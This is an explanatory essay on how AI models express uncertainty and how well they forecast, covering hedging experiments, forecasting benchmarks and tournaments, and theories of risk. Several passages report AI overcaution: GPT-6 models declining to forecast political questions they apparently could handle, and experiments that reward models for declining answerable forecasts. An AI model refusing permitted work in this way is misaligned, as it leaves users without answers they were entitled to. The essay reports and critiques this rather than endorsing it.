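*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the share of people who would rely on an AI model's answer, depending on how it began. Only 4% would rely on one beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 96% for "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording had large effects, with the share rising from 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 answers per phrase, so the exact order of similar phrases means little, but the overall pattern is too strong to be due to chance.

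When people see a full answer, they may not rely on it in the way they say they would. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for half of the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

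| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | (58%) | 74% |

(The 58% is how often people without the AI happened to reach the same answer.) Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They also lowered people's willingness to use the system in future from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

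The hedges in this experiment were assigned at random, so they carried no information about whether an answer was right. They still helped, because the AI was wrong so often that almost anything that made people check its answers was an improvement. If a model were right 95% of the time, random hedging would mostly turn people away from correct answers. There was some sign of this even here, since an impersonal hedge cut the share of people who answered correctly from 95% to 83% when the AI was right.

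A hedge should help more if it appears when the model is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 301 participants read models' explanations for their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was correct, then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned internally, which users don't normally see. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and their estimates were worse than the internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

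Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with language expressing low, medium or high confidence. When that language matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their usual wording did not convey. However, the study used trivia and exam questions with known answers, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Matching the wording to the internal probability would help with a forecast only if that probability were also informative about the future.

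How often people rely on an AI's reply also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

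To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied these rates by how often OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain:

English: 0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 7.5%

Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 ≈ 11.7%

GPT-4o hedged much more often in Japanese than in English, but this did not make Japanese speakers safer. Japanese speakers also hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge stands out less, and the same people who heeded "I think" in English were more inclined to ignore its Japanese equivalent. A developer who tunes a model's hedges on English speakers can't assume that a translation will have the same effect. The effect of a percentage might change less in translation, although Rathi and colleagues did not test one.

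### After a refusal

We have little evidence about what people do when a model declines to answer. None of the AI experiments above included a refusal, so they didn't measure how many people would give up, ask another model or guess.

The nearest substitute for people who were refused an answer is the group in the medical experiment that had no AI. About 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges, and they got more questions right than that group did. So a refusal might help people by sending them to better sources, but that depends on how good the model is. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% when the answer was right, and lowered it from 65% to 33% when the answer was wrong. The harm from a wrong answer was about three times the benefit from a right one, so if those effects stayed the same, the AI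 would have needed to be right about 75% of the time to break even. This is a rough figure from eight questions, but it suggests that a model has to be fairly accurate before its confident answers help people more than no answer would.

Those participants were also paid, and a careful search could answer every question. Someone who asks whether Bitcoin will rise, or why Acme wants XYZ, will find only other people's guesses. Some of those guesses will be worse than the model's, and many will give no indication of uncertainty. Refusals are therefore probably more helpful for questions whose answers can be found than for questions nobody can answer, but this needs testing with real users.

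### "How long do I have?"

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient with incurable cancer asks how long they have to live. A doctor can say that nobody knows, which is true but leaves the patient to imagine an answer. The doctor can also give a single figure, usually the median, which is the time by which half of similar patients have died. A patient who hears "12 months" may mistake it for a deadline.

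Some cancer doctors instead describe a worst case, a typical case and a best case. Simple arithmetic shows how much the single figure leaves out. Suppose the median is 12 months and the risk of dying stays the same from month to month. The share of patients still alive after t months is then 0.5 raised to the power t/12, which gives:

- Worst case: one patient in ten dies within about 2 months.
- Typical case: the middle half die between about 5 and 24 months.
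- Best case: one patient in ten lives longer than about 40 months.

Real survival curves differ from this one, and a doctor would use figures for the patient's own disease. But the three cases avoid two of the problems in the experiments. They give numbers instead of "it's hard to say", and they show how many patients fall into each group, which explains the width of the range. The readers of the unemployment figures had no such explanation. Dying patients may not react to a range as calmly as those readers did, and a doctor can first ask how much the patient wants to know.

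The three cases are also useful for different decisions. A patient deciding whether to make a will this week needs to know the worst case, while one thinking of spending all their savings this year needs to know the best case.

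## How well do models forecast events that have not happened?

Someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold has far fewer past cases to go on than a doctor estimating survival, who can draw on thousands of earlier patients. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and checking which came true, which hardly anyone had done before. He published the results in 2005, and the experts had done barely better than random guessing, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

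Some people forecast reliably well, though. Tetlock and his colleagues found them by running tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for the same events. They called people with a proven record among the most accurate "superforecasters". Superforecasters tend to start from base rates and revise their forecasts often as news comes in. Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves accuracy too.

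Averaging forecasts helps even when nobody knows in advance which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while a combined forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.585 and the combined forecast scores 0.5625. The combined forecast does better than the average forecaster in both cases.

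### Why the questions should still be open

The safest way to test a model's forecasting is to ask about events that have not happened yet, because the model can't have seen the outcomes. But researchers may have to wait months for the results, so many use backtests instead. In a backtest, the model answers a question about a past event as if it had not happened yet.

The answer can leak into a backtest. The model's training text may include the outcome, and the text's stated cutoff date is often only an estimate. Asking the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. Web searches can also reveal the answer, because a page with an old address may contain updated text or a sidebar of newer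 headlines.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models on 287 questions set as of July 1, 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. A separate model, which did not see the question, checked each web page for information from after July 1 and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Without such screening, a backtest could easily make a model look much better at forecasting than it is.

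Several early claims that models had matched top human forecasters came from backtests. In one, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Before a statistical correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

### ForecastBench

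ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, uses only questions that are still open. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia, and 250 market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A dataset question might be whether a share price will have risen by a given date. Market questions are more often about one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

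The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Harford reports the following scores from autumn 2026. The right-hand column shows the Brier score calculated back from each index, which ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty.

| Forecaster | Index | Implied Brier score |
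|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary language models | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |

A forecaster can score 69 while being right much more than 69% of the time. Harford explains that a forecaster would get this score by giving about 69% to events that all happened and about 31% to events that never did. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 11% or 89% would also score about 69, and would pick the wrong side on about one question in nine.

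Harford describes ordinary people and ordinary models as much closer to the dart-throwing chimps than to perfection. That is a fair reading of the index, though it is unreasonable to expect a perfect score on events that depend partly on chance. The score also depends on the questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) finds that half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Anyone can score well on questions like those, so comparing forecasters' scores is more informative than looking at one score alone.

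### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and the institute says they fit parity better than an AI lead.

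Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores are out of date. They come from 39 superforecasters who each answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment points out that in practice superforecasters discuss and update their forecasts, and that teams did better than individuals in earlier trials.

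To account for the age of the scores, the institute adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have since settled, and the market scored 0.1003, a margin of 0.0173 in the superforecasters' favor. Dominus checked whether they had been lucky with their mix of easy and hard questions, but correcting for the mix changed the margin only to 0.0179.

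That is reassuring about the adjustment, but 57 questions are not many, and no adjustment can show how well the same people would have done if they had updated their forecasts. They do get some of the benefit of teamwork, because ForecastBench scores the median of their forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model.

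The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects a single new round to go out of date in the same way.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that a system can copy the market. ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what pure copying would earn on the market questions in August 2026:

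| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Copying therefore can't explain the top of the table. If Cassi's system had looked up the newer price on the due date, it would have scored 72.3 and still been ahead. The superforecasters also saw the old price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

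The objection is much stronger for most of the field. Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the displayed price would have. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the due-date price, a harsher standard because nobody had been shown it. He found that 442 were significantly worse than that price. None was clearly better once he allowed for running 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

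Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that models can forecast about as well as a prediction market without seeing its prices. They blocked known prediction-market sites and compared eight models' forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Six models scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it. The test had only 54 questions, too few to establish whether the models or the market forecast better, but the similar scores are hard to attribute to copying.

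### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human scores by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It picks ten professional forecasters, called Pros, for their records on the site. The bots first compete on a separate set of questions, and the ten best form a team. In spring 2026, the two teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

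For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the teams were really equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series of scores.

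| Season | Bot team's score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

(A one-sided test asks only whether the Pros were better. Doubling the spring figure, to about 0.49, makes it comparable with the summer one.)

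A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the true outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but the change from spring to summer could easily be noise. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a plausible range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the Pros may still have a small real lead. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still winning by a large margin, which was true of the results up to mid-2025 but not of the newer ones.

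In the summer, four of the ten Pros still individually finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots would have scored −12.08, so averaging helps only if most of the forecasts are reasonably good.

Metaculus also runs a public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls results like this "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they come close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the answer.

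### How forecasting systems work

The systems at the top of these tables usually run ordinary commercial models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one of them, built by FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system divided the research among several copies of the model and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. This took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether any of them was right, but the agreement suggests that a machine can reproduce an expert's reasoning on a question like this in minutes.

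Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before producing the final number.

Successful forecasting bots automate many of the habits that Tetlock found in good human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of 39 people who entered bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament. The prize-winners' bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 said they rigorously calculated base rates, compared with only 7% of the bottom half. A survey this small can't show that these habits caused the bots' success.

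Some developers also use a system's track record to correct its final estimate, as someone could have done for the cake seller's overconfident model. One such method improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

The main advantage of models is that they can do long, tedious research quickly. De Neufville says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents.

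### How far behind are ordinary chat models?

Most people who ask an AI model about the future use ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, without the surrounding program. On ForecastBench, ordinary models trail the best specialised systems by nearly eight points and are slightly worse than ordinary people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nevertheless estimates that ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

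The gap of about 0.055 Brier points between ordinary models and specialised systems is more likely to come mainly from access to news than from reasoning ability. ForecastBench gives its own test models no news, while the specialised systems search for it. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that leading models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that pace, ordinary models would need more than three years to close the gap, though progress has probably sped up since.

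Metaculus's comparison better reflects the chat models people use today, because it gives the plain models news as well. Each of these in-house bots runs a search, answers a single prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers. In the fall of 2025, the top five specialised bots beat their plain equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equalled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. In spring 2026, the best plain bot came 18th out of 173.

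Models also tend to forecast better when they reason for longer. Metaculus entered eight models in two versions each, and the version set to reason for longer did better in all eight cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the longer-reasoning version scored 11.3 against the other in-house bots, compared with 4.6 for the shorter-reasoning one. A quick reply from a free chat service may therefore contain a noticeably worse forecast than the same company's model could produce with more reasoning.

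### Asking a chat model about the future

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing how well a current chat model forecasts with ordinary search tools. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.0 on the index and GPT-6 Astra 54.3, not much better than the 50 for always saying 50%. With search, they scored 57.5 and 58.4. These scores are not comparable with ForecastBench's because the questions are different. Even the highest score, 58.4, means a squared error only about 31% lower than always saying 50% would give. On about a quarter of the questions, the eight models did worse on average than if they had said 50%, with or without search.

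A model with a search tool may not use it much. Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question, and the models that read the most improved the most. Search also helped little or made forecasts worse on questions about geopolitics, perhaps because the news before an event is largely other people's predictions. Average scores across the models ranged from about 49 on culture and 50 on weather to 63 on health, so a model's overall score may be a poor guide to the accuracy of any one answer.

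GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities differed from the actual rates by about 6 percentage points on average, and Opus 5.5's by 11, although the two models were almost equally accurate by the index. An error of 11 points could easily put a forecast on the wrong side of the cake seller's threshold.

The GPT-6 models also declined to forecast some questions, mostly political ones. Forecasting tournaments often include political questions, and specialised systems built on similar models routinely answer them, so it seems unlikely that the models declined because they lacked the ability.

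Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Alexander would trust AI forecasters on who will win the next election, but is much less sure about trusting them on slow social changes over several decades. He also notes that models did worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

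The tournament questions are also far more precise than most questions people type. Metaculus specifies the date, the threshold and the source that will be used to settle the question. It also prompts the bot to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how events could lead to either answer. Someone who types "Will mortgages get cheaper?" gives neither a date nor an amount, so the model has to choose both before it can estimate anything. If it replies that there is a 60% chance that the average 30-year rate will be at least half a percentage point lower by next December, the person can see which question it answered and can later check the forecast.

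## When is a future event too unpredictable to forecast?

A precise question can still be unpredictable. "Will Bitcoin be higher in 30 days than it is today?" has a date, a threshold and a public record that will settle it, but a coin toss predicts the answer about as well as any other method. Economists have argued for a century about whether some questions are even less predictable and have no probability at all.

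### Knight, Keynes and the betting view

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With a risk, people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. Uncertainty means that people don't know these frequencies, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

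The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), used examples to make a similar distinction. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he thought even the weather was only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given copper price twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and calculable risk as the special case.

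The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proposed an alternative in 1926, which was to measure a belief by the odds at which someone would bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if copper costs more in twenty years than it does now. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, your probability is 60%. Your odds also have to be consistent. If you would also pay 60 cents for a ticket on copper *not* costing more, you would spend $1.20 on two tickets that together always pay $1.

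De Finetti, who independently reached much the same view, wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in a preface reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. He meant that probabilities exist only in people's minds. If he was right, people can state a probability without a scientific basis for it, because they are only reporting a belief.

The two sides disagree less than one might expect about what to do. Knight conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference when only a single case is at stake. Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. It is harder to decide whether such a number is worth telling anyone else. Consistent odds protect a bettor from a guaranteed loss, but they can still be inaccurate, since someone who knows nothing about copper can say 60% and 40% as consistently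 as an expert.

Knight noted that even if every event is unique, one person's judgments form a group, and their successes and failures show some regularity. This suggests that judgments about unique events can be tested as a group. Forecasting tournaments do this by scoring a forecaster over many unrelated questions.

Keynes also wrote that people cope with not knowing by assuming the present will continue, trusting current prices and copying the average opinion. He meant this as criticism, but base rates, market prices and averaged forecasts have been three of the best tools in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly cover events weeks or months away, though, and Keynes complained that such methods can fail suddenly when conditions change.

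### A coin, a share price and the next fifty years

Both sides would give a coin toss 50%.

Whether a share will be worth more in ten days is a risk by Knight's definition, though it sounds like something Keynes would have called uncertain. Nobody can say which way the price will move, but the probability is well established because prices rose in roughly half of the thousands of earlier ten-day periods on record.

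The state of the world in fifty years is much harder to forecast. You could give odds on whether most people will live in democracies in 2076, but there is no set of similar worlds in which to count how often that happened. The difficulty also depends on the question, since most people would bet heavily that Iceland will still be an independent country.

People therefore call an event unpredictable either because forecasters can't do much better than the base rate, as with the share price, or because nobody knows the base rate, as with democracy in 2076. "About 50%" is a good answer to the question about the share price but may be a poor answer to the one about democracy.

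### Twelve models and a market panel

In August 2026, Aggarwal reported a test of how 12 leading models handle questions like the one about the share price. He gave them 40 cases and asked whether a price would be higher ten trading days later. All the dates fell after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of the cases. Each model acted as an assistant to an analyst with a client. It could give its "best directional probabilistic call", search the web, or decline and tell the client that no tool or analysis could reliably settle the question.

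| What the model saw | Chose to answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel contained figures that traders look at, such as moving averages and measures of momentum. To test whether the models were responding to these figures, Aggarwal ran a second experiment on 24 cases, replacing some or all of the figures with the same asset's figures from another date.

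| Panel | Chose to answer |
|---|---|
| Short panel with real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel with false indicators but real prices | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure false | 36.8% |

On average, a false panel of indicators led models to answer about as often as a real one. In a test of seven models on cryptocurrency questions, the share of answers also rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

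The models behind these averages differed greatly. In the second experiment, four models never answered and three nearly always did, whatever they were shown. Three Claude models, made by Anthropic, accounted for most of the change. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel and 62.5% with the full one. A model's behavior also varied between sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% of the time with the real panel here, but 86.1% of the time on a later set covering cryptocurrencies, sports and weather.

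The models could read the panels accurately. On that later set, Aggarwal also asked questions that the data did answer, such as whether a momentum indicator was above 42.6. The models answered all 859 of these questions and got one wrong.

Aggarwal also had the models first classify whether the outcome was knowable. With the full panel, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and then almost never answered. This instruction cut the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. Aggarwal concludes that the models can judge what is knowable but don't use that judgment before deciding whether to answer. That may be right, but the classification step also hinted at the expected response, since the option to decline described the outcome as "genuinely unpredictable", and the instruction to be diligent contained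 no such hint.

### Is "about 50%" a failure?

Aggarwal counts any answer as a failure, whatever probability it gives. But with the full panel, only 7.5% of all replies gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%, and about six in seven answers fell between 35% and 65%.

Suppose an event really has a 50% chance. The average squared error of a forecast that is *d* away from 50% is then

0.5 × (0.5 − d)² + 0.5 × (0.5 + d)² = 0.25 + d².

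A forecast of exactly 50% therefore matches the 0.25 baseline. A forecast of 58% or 42%, about as far from 50% as the models' forecasts were on average, adds only 0.0064 to the score. The models actually scored 0.281, noticeably worse than 0.2564, because their forecasts were usually on the wrong side of 50%. Events to which they gave 55–65% happened 35.3% of the time, and events to which they gave 35–45% happened 66.7% of the time.

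The models probably did worse than chance because they mostly followed recent trends, which tended to reverse in these cases. A trader could have made money here by betting against their answers, but that wouldn't work in general if short-term prices are close to coin flips. Aggarwal found that the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, so the 257 answers amount to far fewer independent tests. The result gives no reason to trust the models' leanings, but it doesn't show that they would be reliably wrong in future.

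Even a small lean away from 50% can do harm when the true probability is 50%. A client who believes 58% and bets $100 at even odds expects to gain $16 on average, but the true expected gain is zero, or negative after fees. This harm comes from the eight points of false confidence, so an estimate of 50% would not have caused it.

The experiment's design also made "50%" an awkward reply. Models that chose to answer were asked for a directional call, and Aggarwal reports that the effect disappeared in pilot runs when the prompt included wording such as "50 = coin flip". So the experiment mainly shows that some models will pick a direction when invited to and shown an official-looking panel. It is weaker evidence that they should have declined to give a probability.

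For the question of whether Bitcoin will rise, "about 50%" and "nobody can know" tell the user nearly the same thing, which is not to bet on the direction. For other questions they differ:

- **The base rate may be far from 50%.** Nobody can know whether Bitcoin will lose half its value next month, but the chance is much lower than 50%. "Nobody can know" gives no hint of that.
- **More information may or may not help.** A model might say 50% about a coin, or about a foreign word it could look up. "Nobody can know" at least tells the user to stop searching.
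- **The size of the change may matter more than its direction.** Someone deciding how much to invest needs to know how far the price could fall, and neither reply tells them.

A model can avoid most of these problems with one sentence, such as "It's about 50%, and neither I nor any analyst can do much better than that." Aggarwal's option to decline was close to this, because it told the client why there was no better answer.

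Aggarwal's scoring is least convincing for weather. The models had to say whether it would rain ten days later, and the panel included the probability of rain from professional forecasting models. Those forecasts have some skill at ten days, so a model that was given 24% and answered 24% may have been right, as he acknowledges, but his scoring counted that answer as a failure. Weather also showed the largest rise of the three later subjects, from 9.1% to 55.7%. He had no outcomes to check the answers against for either weather or sports.

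Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline, using 540 invented cases that mostly involved dice, coins and timers. The model then declined or searched in all 40 of the original price cases, while still answering questions that the panel could settle. However, the training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. When a rigid format left the model no room to reason, its confidence on answerable questions averaged 84.0%, but it got 57.2% of them right. Teaching a model to decline in this way may worsen the estimates it does give.

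### When past frequencies mislead

The base rate for share prices is reliable but hard to improve on, whereas the base rate for AI progress has been misleading. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems announced in 2000. Mathematicians solved one in the first 25 years, a base rate of about 4% a year. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. AI seems to have solved one in September, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

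One such surprise proves little, since things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But forecasters have made the same mistake repeatedly. In a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which polls 339 experts, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

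A 2022 tournament provides more systematic evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
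| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes all depend on how quickly AI improves, so the table is better evidence of one large error about the pace of AI than of four separate errors. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. A single shared error is more worrying for a user, because asking several questions about AI would not average it away.

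Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too slow. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

Technology sometimes moves more slowly than people expect. In the same 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A model that sped up every technology forecast would have done worse on hydrogen. Forecasters also got some things about AI right. Todd notes that most expected it to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little.

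Despite this record, people who were told "I don't know" and left to guess would probably have been further off, since members of the public who answered the tournament's questions did much worse than the superforecasters and experts. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. When someone asks about AI progress, a model could start from the recent trend and mention that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress.

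### How accuracy falls with distance

Few researchers have tested forecasts over decades, because they have to wait that long for the results. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change.

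| Topic | Forecasters | Brier score | Discrimination as a share of base-rate uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 59% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 30% |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 26% |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 30% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than the base rate, even though that rate was known only in hindsight. Specialists on borders also did better than the base rate, but no better than other forecasters. Errors grew by about 0.002 Brier points a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders.

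Part of that growth has nothing to do with poorer foresight. A rare event becomes more likely over a longer period, so even the base rate leaves more uncertainty. Within 5 years, one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true, and within 25 years five had. Multiplying each rate by one minus itself gives

5 years: 0.024 × 0.976 ≈ 0.023

25 years: 0.119 × 0.881 ≈ 0.105.

Base-rate uncertainty therefore rose by about 0.004 a year, twice as fast as the forecasters' errors did. On this topic, the forecasters did not lose their advantage over the base rate as they predicted further ahead.

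The study was small, and many of the forecasters answered quickly. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead. The results are evidence that long-range forecasting is not always hopeless, but not that a forecast for 2050 is usually good.

Quantities that change slowly can be surprisingly predictable. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, lists a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 3% lower. The population was easier to forecast because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

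Occasional disasters are harder, because small errors in the yearly risk add up. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the yearly risk of a major war is 0.5%, the chance of one within fifty years is 22%. That chance rises to 39% with a yearly risk of 1% and 64% with a yearly risk of 2%. Few people could confidently say whether the yearly risk is 0.5% or 2%, yet that difference determines whether a war by 2076 is unlikely or probable. Keynes's example of a European war involves this kind of uncertainty. The betting view still allows a single number, but the forecaster should also state the yearly risk it assumes.

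### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the event it predicts. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Forecasts can also change events unintentionally.

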